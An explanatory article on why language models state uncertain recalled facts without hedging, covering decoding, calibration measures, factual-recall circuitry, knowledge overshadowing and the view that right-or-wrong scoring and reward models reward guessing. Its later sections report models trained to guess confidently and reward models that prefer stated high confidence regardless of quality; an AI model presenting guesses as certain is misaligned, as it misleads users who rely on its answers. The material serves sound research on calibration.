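# Why language models state doubtful recalled facts as certain

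## How a language model answers a factual question, and what calibrated confidence means

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one, and people use them to look up facts, such as who wrote a book, which city hosted a congress, or when a king died. A model that answers without searching the web can use only the information stored during training in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Some of its wrong answers are near misses, which are the right kind of answer and close to the question or to the correct answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answers Moscow when the correct answer is Saint Petersburg. In another of their examples, a model answers George Washington Carver, the agricultural scientist, when the correct answer is George Washington.

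Most wrong answers contain no hedge, meaning a word or phrase that marks doubt, such as "possibly" or "I think". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put the share at about three quarters for the five models they tested. This is odd because something like doubt exists inside the model. At every step, it computes a probability for each possible continuation, and the two most likely may have similar probabilities.

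### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes as chunks of words. Lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* show that a common word is usually a single token, even a long one like "undoubtedly", while a rare word such as "bestest" breaks into pieces. Names can break too, as with the mistaken "Moscow" above, which begins with the token "Mos".

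At each step, the model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

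A language model answers a question by predicting the next word, as it does with any other text. If the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and signals that an answer should follow, we would expect the model to give "Charles" a high probability. Once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next word.

A program can pick the token in two basic ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" would follow "thanks for" in about a third of runs. Jurafsky and Martin find greedy text too dull and repetitive for most uses, and pure sampling too prone to odd words, because the many improbable tokens have a sizeable combined probability. The usual compromise is to sample with a temperature, a number by which the program divides the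 scores before it applies softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which makes sampling nearly the same as greedy decoding.

The probabilities come from training, which developers carry out in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Training reduces the model's loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer requests. Instruction tuning uses the same loss on requests paired with good responses. After that, developers grade whole responses. They may train the model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, or they may use reinforcement learning, which makes a response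 more probable when it earns a high reward. The reward can come from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences, or from a fixed rule that checks the answer, a variant that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes. An important difference from pretraining is that the reward depends on the text the model produces, while the pretraining loss depends on the probabilities it assigns. All the stages after pretraining are called post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of one model family. Its base model learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and post-training turned it into a "Think" version that writes out its reasoning first and an "Instruct" version that answers directly.

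### How a close second disappears

Suppose someone asks a model which city a minor painter came from, and each city's name is a single token. The model assigns appreciable probability to two candidate answers, Lyon (45%) and Marseille (40%), and spreads the other 15% over a dozen towns.

With greedy decoding, the model writes "She came from" and then "Lyon". It is then continuing a text in which the painter came from Lyon, so the tokens that follow (a full stop, or a remark about the city's silk trade) may each be close to certain. The finished sentence doesn't show that Marseille had 40%, and a model that gave Lyon 99% would have written the same sentence. But if the 45% for Lyon is well calibrated, the sentence is more likely false than true.

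Sampling does not reveal the model's uncertainty to someone who sees a single reply. Forty readers in a hundred would get Marseille, stated just as flatly as Lyon. A low temperature hides how close the two answers are even from someone who asks repeatedly, because at 0.1 Lyon's five-point lead becomes odds of more than three to one. Yeom and colleagues use the term "commitment step" for the step that selects the answer, which here is the one that produces "Lyon".

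The same mechanism can produce a sentence that expresses doubt. "She came from Lyon, or possibly Marseille" is also a string of tokens with a probability, and a model would write it if training had made such sentences probable when a recalled fact is doubtful. Researchers disagree about why training so seldom does this.

### Four things that "confidence" can mean

Reports that a model was "90% confident" can refer to different quantities. The most direct is the probability of one token, such as 0.45 for "Lyon" in the example. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole string. Many commercial services withhold these numbers from users. The cloud service that Sadi and colleagues used returned empty probability fields on every call.

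Token probabilities also mislead in two ways. Researchers often average them over a sentence, and the average mostly measures how predictable the phrasing is. If "She", "came", "from" and the full stop each had a probability of 0.98, the average for the Lyon sentence would be 0.87, almost double the probability of "Lyon", which is the figure that matters. Different answers can also share their first token. Yeom and colleagues mention a model that produces Adam Levine where the answer is Adam Smith, and a high probability on "Adam" does not show whether the model will name the singer or the economist.

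A better measure of this doubt is the probability of an answer summed over its surface forms, the different wordings that mean the same thing. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that these wordings split the available probability, so "computer" loses some of its share to "PC" although both are right. Nobody can list every wording, so researchers estimate the sum by asking the same question many times. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning (using another language model for free-text answers) and took the largest group's share as the confidence. For the painter, some 22 or 23 responses would name Lyon and about 20 Marseille, which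 would reveal the near tie. Yeom and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by adding up, at the commitment step, the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the correct answer. This requires knowing the correct answer beforehand, so the method is useful for research but can't be used to warn a user.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, for example "I am 80% sure". The "80" is generated text like the rest of the reply, and the decoding procedure doesn't tie it to the 45% probability of "Lyon". Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, observed that models favour multiples of five, and that their stated confidence sometimes falls below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

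A model also signals confidence through the hedges it writes, or leaves out, without being prompted. For most users this is the only signal available, and it is the hardest to turn into a number. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to give a lower and an upper bound for the confidence that a hedged answer conveys. The English speakers' ranges were on average 23 percentage points wide. Interpretations also differed by language, with Japanese speakers taking the most confident phrasings as weaker than others did. Even a hedge that matched the model's probabilities exactly would therefore give readers only a rough idea of its confidence.

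### Calibration and how to measure it

Any of these four signals can be well or badly calibrated. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 70% of the answers given a confidence of 70% should be right. It applies to a large set of answers, not to any single one. It is also separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

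Three numbers recur in the research, and all of them need only a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, say 80–90% and 90–100%, and averages the mismatch:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Zero is perfect, though the result depends on how one draws the bins. The Brier score skips the bins and takes the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

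Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower score is better, and in the long run a model gets its best score only by reporting the true probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with ties counting as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of right from wrong answers gives 1.

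The three can disagree sharply. Take ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and three invented confidence signals for the same ten.

| Signal | Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 95% for the seven right answers, 85% for the three wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Informative | 100% for five right answers, 40% for the other five, of which two are right | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

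The flat signal is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. It tells a reader that about three answers in ten are wrong, but not which ones. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The inflated signal is poorly calibrated, since the answers it labels 85% are all wrong, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Someone who noticed the pattern could correct it by relabelling 95% as 100% and 85% as 0%. Relabelling can't fix the flat signal, because all ten answers have the same label.

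The Brier score, where lower is better, is almost the same for the flat and inflated signals. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the set of answers, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three signals. Resolution measures how well a signal sorts answers into groups with different accuracy, and it is subtracted from the score, while miscalibration is added. The flat signal has no resolution and no miscalibration, so it scores 0.21. The inflated signal's resolution of 0.21 nearly cancels its miscalibration of 0.22, so it scores 0.22. The informative signal has a resolution of 0.09 and no miscalibration, so it scores 0.12.

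Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rank AUROC below the calibration measures for practical use because ranking answers by confidence does not make the confidence numbers themselves meaningful. That is a fair objection when a user has a single answer and nothing to rank it against. For near misses, though, separating right answers from wrong ones is harder to achieve than calibration. A general notice that three answers in ten are wrong would be accurate, but it would not have singled out Moscow as doubtful.

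Terranova and colleagues compared the four kinds of confidence across 23 variants of openly available models and found large differences in calibration. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. When some of the models had to answer in their own words, hedges were better calibrated than the average token probability, with an ECE of 0.49 compared with 0.54. Both figures are very poor, though the averaging problem described above probably explains part of the error for token probability.

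Calibration is better when probabilities are summed over the different wordings of each answer, at least before post-training. In more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated in this sense when they answered directly. So if a base model's samples split 45 to 40 between Lyon and Marseille, the split is probably a rough guide to how likely each answer is to be correct. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

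Few calibration figures have been published for the assistants people use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports included results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration scores, though OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included one.

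## Where the competing answers come from

Researchers can partly trace the computation that produces the 45% for Lyon and 40% for Marseille in the painter example. Current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each token has a representation, which is a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward sublayers, usually called MLPs, work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's representation into scores for the next token. Because the layers only add to the representation, the score for "Lyon" is close to a sum of contributions from many parts of the model.

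### From a name to its attributes

The standard account of how a model recalls a fact comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word, "Apple", is the answer. They stopped attention heads from reading particular words, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

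The researchers describe three steps. First, in the early layers, the model gathers associations at the last token of the name. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "comics", "Tony" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the 50 words ranked highest by the representation at that token were related to the subject. Most of these related words came from the early MLPs, since switching those off cut their share by about 88%. Second, information about the relation (here, "is owned by") reaches the final token of the prompt. Third, attention heads in the upper layers fetch the attribute that fits. When the researchers cut the final token off from the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

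So a name brings up far more than the one attribute needed to complete the prompt. In a prompt like the one about Beats Music, the model processes the name before it reaches the words that specify which attribute to look up. The last step must then select that attribute, and later work showed that it does this less cleanly than the three-step account suggests.

### Several pathways raise the same answer

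Researchers at Anthropic traced how a small 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%, and two pathways contributed to that answer. Both ran through features, which are patterns of activity that researchers label by the text that triggers them. One pathway started from the name and ran through features related to basketball, raising the score of "basketball" and lowering that of "football". The other started from the words "plays" and "sport" and ran through features labelled "say a sport", which raised the scores of basketball, football and other sports together. Suppressing either pathway at its source had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a much smaller one on the other pathway, so the two work largely in parallel.

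"Basketball" scores highest because both pathways support it. But the second pathway also supports sports unrelated to Jordan, which raises the scores of wrong answers of the right kind.

A single traced prompt is weak evidence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and estimate that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) provide earlier and broader support in *Summing Up The Facts*. They measured how much each attention head in the model Pythia-2.8b added directly to the score of each possible answer, using 106 prompts that covered ten relations.

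Some attention heads attend mainly to the name and raise the scores of words associated with it, whatever the prompt asks. For example, they raise the score of "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads attend mainly to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the requested kind, largely regardless of the name. The MLPs at the final token do much the same. A third group of heads attends to both the name and the relation. Most of these components could not produce the right answer alone, but they all add to its score.

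The answers that rank behind the correct one fit this account. The table gives examples from Chughtai and colleagues' data, with each answer's rank among all tokens.

| Prompt | Correct answer | Other answers of the right kind | Other associations with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brady plays the sport of | football (1st) | golf (3rd), baseball (4th) | quarterback (5th) |
| Alan Turing is a professor at the university of | Manchester (1st) | Cambridge (2nd), Edinburgh (3rd) | computer science (14th) |
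| The Colosseum is in the country of | Italy (1st) | Albania (2nd), Egypt (14th) | Rome (3rd) |

Cambridge, where Turing studied, fits both the name and the relation. Albania seems to fit only in that it is a country. A high rank doesn't imply a high probability, though, and not every fact has close competitors. For the capital of England, the highest-ranked wrong city on the researchers' list came 36th.

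Chughtai and colleagues also suggest why training leaves so many wrong answers with a raised score. When the correct answer is well ahead, as it is for Michael Jordan, the others end up with very little probability, so raising their scores barely increases the training loss. A minor painter's name adds little to the correct city's score, and the boost that all cities share can leave several of them close together.

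### What later work changed

Both of these studies selected prompts that the models could answer, so they show where competing answers come from but not how often the models give a wrong one. Later studies kept the general outline but revised parts of it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reported that GPT-type models relied on early MLPs for stored facts, as Geva and colleagues had found, but that Qwen-type models relied more on attention.

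Contributions have also been found to add up in newer models. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied facts that change over time. The correct continuation of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid if the prompt begins "In 2010" and Juventus if it begins "In 2020", so a model that gets both right must have stored both. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the year affected the answer by two routes, whose effects added up. It changed which answers the name's representation favoured, and information about the year also reached the final token directly. When the researchers copied the name's representation from one year's prompt into another's, the model favoured the first year's answer more and the second year's less, while its support for other years' answers barely changed. They conclude that recall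 is better described as selecting among competing answers than as retrieving a single stored one.

The order in which a model works out an answer also helps explain why its errors are of the right kind. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the final token's representation from one prompt into another at different depths. When the original prompt asks for the capital of France and the copy comes from a prompt about the language of Japan, copies made in the middle layers tended to produce "French", which combines the copied relation with the original country. Only late copies tended to produce "Japanese". Across four models, the copied relation determined the output 10 to 16 layers before the copied country did. Agarwal used simple fill-in-the-blank prompts and did not study mistakes. Still, if the relation is fixed that early, an error in the later layers should produce the wrong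 capital rather than a language or a river.

### A small lead decides the answer

The painter example, with invented scores, shows how this works. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens: three cities and "watercolour", which she was known for. One pathway starts from her name and another from the request for a city.

| Token | From the name | From "say a city" | Total score | Probability |
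|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 2.12 | 3.00 | 5.12 | 45% |
| Marseille | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 40% |
| Paris | 0.60 | 3.20 | 3.80 | 12% |
| watercolour | 2.40 | 0.00 | 2.40 | 3% |

Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total for all tokens:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

For Lyon this is 167.3 ÷ 371.5, or 45%. From the name alone, "watercolour" would have scored highest. The second pathway gives Lyon and Marseille three points that "watercolour" doesn't get, which multiplies each city's odds relative to "watercolour" by e³, about 20. Because both cities get the same three points, the odds between them depend only on the 0.12-point difference in the first column, which makes Lyon e^0.12, or about 1.13, times as probable as Marseille. If Lyon's score were 0.2 lower, a greedy decoder would write "Marseille".

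If the model has nothing stored under the painter's name, the first column is all zeros. Paris then has the highest probability, 37%, and cities together still get over 98%. Something like this happened when Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format. The model did not recognise the name and continued with "Pickleball".

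A real model's probabilities for answers about an unknown name can be less even than in this example. In *Contrastive Projection* (2026), invented names contributed nothing to the model's computation beyond fragments of the names themselves, yet the model still gave specific, confident answers. Entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread, was not enough on its own to distinguish these answers from real recall. One answer can therefore be much more probable than any other even when the model is guessing.

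### Frequent facts crowd out rarer ones

A model can also give a wrong answer because that answer appeared more often in its training text. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked the open model OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists. It named Fei-Fei Li, but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in OLMo's public training text and none of female ones. They call it knowledge overshadowing when a model answers a more common version of the question and ignores the detail that makes the question different.

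To control the frequencies, the researchers trained five models further on invented facts. Each dataset paired a common type of question with a rare one that was similar but had a different answer, and the common type appeared 10 to 100 times as often. They then divided the rate at which the models gave the common answer to the rare question by the rate at which they gave it to the common question. For questions about when an event happened, this figure rose for Llama-2-7B from 45.7% when the common type was 10 times as frequent to 70.5% when it was 100 times as frequent. For the much smaller Pythia-410M, it rose from 16.5% to 26.3%. The models had seen the right answer to the rare question during this training, so missing data alone does not explain the errors.

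In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial data and fitted a formula to the error rate R:

R = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of the ratio should therefore add the same number of percentage points to the error rate. The error rate rose in the same way with the proportion of the question that the two versions share, so a model is more likely to miss a single distinguishing word in a long question. Formulas fitted to the artificial data predicted error rates on ordinary-language tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%. The formulas are approximate, however. In the 2024 results for Llama-2-7B, doubling the ratio from 25:1 to 50:1 added about 8 points, and doubling it from 50:1 to 100:1 added about 12.

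The follow-up also reports that larger models make more of these errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across five sizes of Pythia, the average error rate on the 2024 study's artificial data rose only from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 82.1% at 2.8 billion, and barely changed in between. The largest model in the follow-up's training experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Very large models can still make these errors, though. When asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The right answer was Yi Tay.

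Overshadowing can be pictured as adding points to a competing answer's score, although Zhang and colleagues did not trace the pathways inside these models. Suppose Lyon is correct, but Marseille appears more often in text about painters, which adds 0.3 points to its score. Marseille then leads Lyon by 47% to 40%, even though the model associates this painter with Lyon as strongly as before.

Similar names cause a related problem. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that three models reliably took a slightly altered spelling of a famous name to mean the famous person. This helps when the user has made a typo, but it could lead a model to give a lesser-known person the famous person's biography. A model can also mix up two people when it has the facts about both. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests for this with questions that fit only one of two similar scientists,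 such as the Nobel-winning chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold. Other questions check whether the model can give the relevant facts about each scientist separately. The study later added 1,500 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings to see whether the pattern it had found for scientists held more generally. Human memory suffers from similar interference, and Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found it in models even for facts supplied in the prompt.

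### A near tie does not produce a hedge

This explains why Marseille can score almost as high as Lyon, or higher, but not why the model writes the higher-scoring name without a hedge. An expression of doubt can also get the highest score. When Lindsey and colleagues asked about Michael Batkin in the chat format, "can't answer" features had more influence on the output than the pathway for naming a sport, and the model produced an apology for not knowing. But those features depend on whether the name is familiar, not on whether two answers are nearly tied. For a near tie to produce "probably Lyon", something in the model would have to raise the score for "probably" when the two cities are only 0.12 points apart, one step before either city appears. The recall pathways described here contain no such connection.

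## The view that models guess because training and scoring reward it

One explanation for why models don't hedge doubtful facts is that developers reward them for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student in a hard exam who writes a plausible answer because a blank earns nothing. They argue that pretraining produces a model that gets some facts wrong, even if every sentence in its training text is true. They also argue that post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but that most tests give that reply the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. In April 2026 *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,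 2026).

### Why error-free training text still produces errors

The first part is a proof that connects two tasks. One is generating text. The other is judging whether a given text is valid, which the researchers call the Is-It-Valid problem. They turn any language model into a judge with a simple rule: accept a text if the model gives it a high enough probability, and reject it otherwise. If the judge makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors. The bound is

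err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- err is the probability that the model produces a text in E.
- err_iiv is the share of texts that the judge gets wrong, in a test where half the texts come from the (error-free) training source and half come at random from E. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
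- δ is the gap between two totals: the probability that the model gives to all the texts the judge accepts, and the probability that those same texts have in the training source.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is composed. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Every wrongly accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The judge can also wrongly reject valid texts. If those texts are common in the training source, the model must give the rejected texts about as much probability in total, to within δ. Little of that probability can fall on valid texts, because there are few of them and each rejected one has at most 1/|E|, so the rest falls on errors.

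For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model puts all its probability on the right date for half the people it is asked about, and spreads it evenly over all 365 dates for the other half. The judge accepts the true dates for the first half but rejects them for the second, because 1/365 is just under the threshold of 1/364. The rejected dates make up a quarter of the test, so err_iiv is 0.25. The accepted dates have half the total probability in both the model and the training source, so δ is zero. The bound is 0.5 − 1/364, or 49.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 49.9%.

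If the model says "I don't know" for everyone in the second half, it makes no errors, but err_iiv is still 0.25. The bound still holds because the model now gives half its probability to "I don't know" where the training text gives dates, which raises δ to 0.5.

So a model can avoid errors only if δ is large, and pretraining keeps δ small. If the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the training loss, so training tends to correct the total. Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration. That word usually refers to a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but δ compares the model with its training text. The model that answers "I don't know" for half the birthdays is badly calibrated in their sense, even though it makes no errors.

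### Facts that appear only once

The researchers then apply the bound to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. For such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

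The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data estimates how often the answer to a question will be missing from that data. The model can only guess at these answers, and a guess at a birthday is nearly always wrong.

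The exact theorem subtracts a few corrections, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of facts seen once, min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, a 20% share and δ equal to zero, the floor for birthdays is about 18%. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model can come close to the floor.

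Miao and Kearns tested an earlier form of this result that did not cover questions or abstention in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, and larger language models that received facts in the prompt. They varied the share of facts seen once, and separately varied miscalibration by giving some training examples extra weight. The results supported the theory.

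The once-seen result is little use for near misses because it sets no minimum error rate for facts that appear many times. In the overshadowing experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the models had seen the right answer in training and still gave the more common one. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually get several mentions online. They attribute this to a poor model, meaning one that cannot represent the facts well enough, and their general bound does cover such errors. Their example is a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "out of", it can't tell whether to continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time when both are equally common, however much text it has seen. For the painter from Lyon or Marseille, the general bound adds little to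 what the 45% and 40% already show.

Kalai and colleagues argue, against some other writers, that hallucinations are inevitable only in base models. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing their paper, adds that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model that knows some has to work out how sure it is.

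### What right-or-wrong marking rewards

The second part of the argument is that models often guess when they could abstain because right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing. A correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, where t is a confidence threshold written into the question. "I don't know" still scores 0. If an answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

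c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if c is greater than t. The table applies it to the painter, assuming the model's 45% for Lyon and 40% for Marseille are accurate. The last column shows the score for naming both cities if graders marked that answer right when either city was correct.

| Threshold t | Deduction for an error | "Lyon" | "Marseille" | "I don't know" | "Lyon or Marseille", if credited |
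|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or wrong) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.20 | −1.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4.50 | −5.00 | 0 | −0.50 |

The best reply is "Lyon" if wrong answers lose no marks, although it is more likely wrong than right, and "I don't know" if they lose 1 mark or more. "Lyon or Marseille" would be true 85% of the time and is the most informative reply the model could give, but neither rule has a mark for such an answer, because both cover only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

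To see how common right-or-wrong marking is, the researchers checked ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chat replies on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

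OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is instead that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their scores, and so select for guessing. This is plausible, but the experiments in the *Nature* paper only show which models and methods a scoring rule favours. They do not follow a model through training to see whether the rule made it guess.

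### What rewards do during training

More direct evidence for the incentive view comes from reinforcement learning, where the score is itself the reward used to train the model. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention, which left many wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that it directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

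The proposed remedy can also go wrong in training. *KARL* describes using a fixed reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which is the rule for t = 0.5. Early in training, the model often produced only wrong answers and abstentions for a given question. Abstaining then received the highest reward, so training reinforced it. Models rapidly learned to abstain, often on every question, and did not recover, because a model that never attempts an answer produces no right answers to reinforce. A scoring rule that is sound for evaluating a finished model can therefore work poorly as a training reward.

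Post-training also damages calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 tested the model on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, using the probabilities it gave to the options A to D. These probabilities closely matched the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning, but not after. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found the same in seven newer open models from the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families. The largest model, Gemma-3-27B, fell from 49.4% to 47.8% accuracy on MMLU-Pro after post-training, while its expected calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48. On the harder GPQA questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

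Right-or-wrong rewards could produce this. If the model's probabilities for the painter are accurate, sampling answers in those proportions will be right about 36% of the time (0.45² + 0.40², plus very little for the other towns). Always writing "Lyon" will be right 45% of the time. The reward therefore favours moving all the probability to Lyon, even though the evidence for Lyon is no stronger.

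Hu and colleagues did not separate the stages of post-training, so we can't tell from their results how much of the damage came from rewards. They did show that some of it is reversible. When they averaged the parameters of each base model with those of its post-trained version, some of the mixtures were more accurate and much better calibrated than the post-trained model. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, one mixture raised accuracy from 29.1% to 33.0% and cut the calibration error from 0.320 to 0.065. Users of a commercial assistant can't do this because they would need access to the model's parameters.

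However, a loss of calibration is not always a sign of guessing. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, notes that GPT-4's post-training reduced both calibration and hallucination. In terms of the theorem, a model that learns to abstain has to move away from the probabilities of its training text.

### Reward models prefer confident answers

Reinforcement learning can also take its reward from a model of human preferences, called a reward model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models rate responses higher for expressing confidence, regardless of their quality. They took pairs of responses from a standard test set, one better and one worse, and added a line to each with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

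When two responses differed only in their stated confidence score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the higher score. This was true of both the better and the worse responses. When the researchers gave the better response a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, the reward models rated the worse response above the better one much more often than they had without the scores.

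The researchers also asked models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10, before and after training on human preferences. The ratings were spread out before this training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards. To test whether the reward was responsible, they retrained a reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. Models trained with it had lower calibration error than models trained with the original reward, and their accuracy was about the same or better. This is good evidence that the reward caused some of the overconfidence. The main experiments used two model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the models gave their confidence as a number on request, so these experiments do not show how the same reward affects a model's unprompted use of phrases like "I think".

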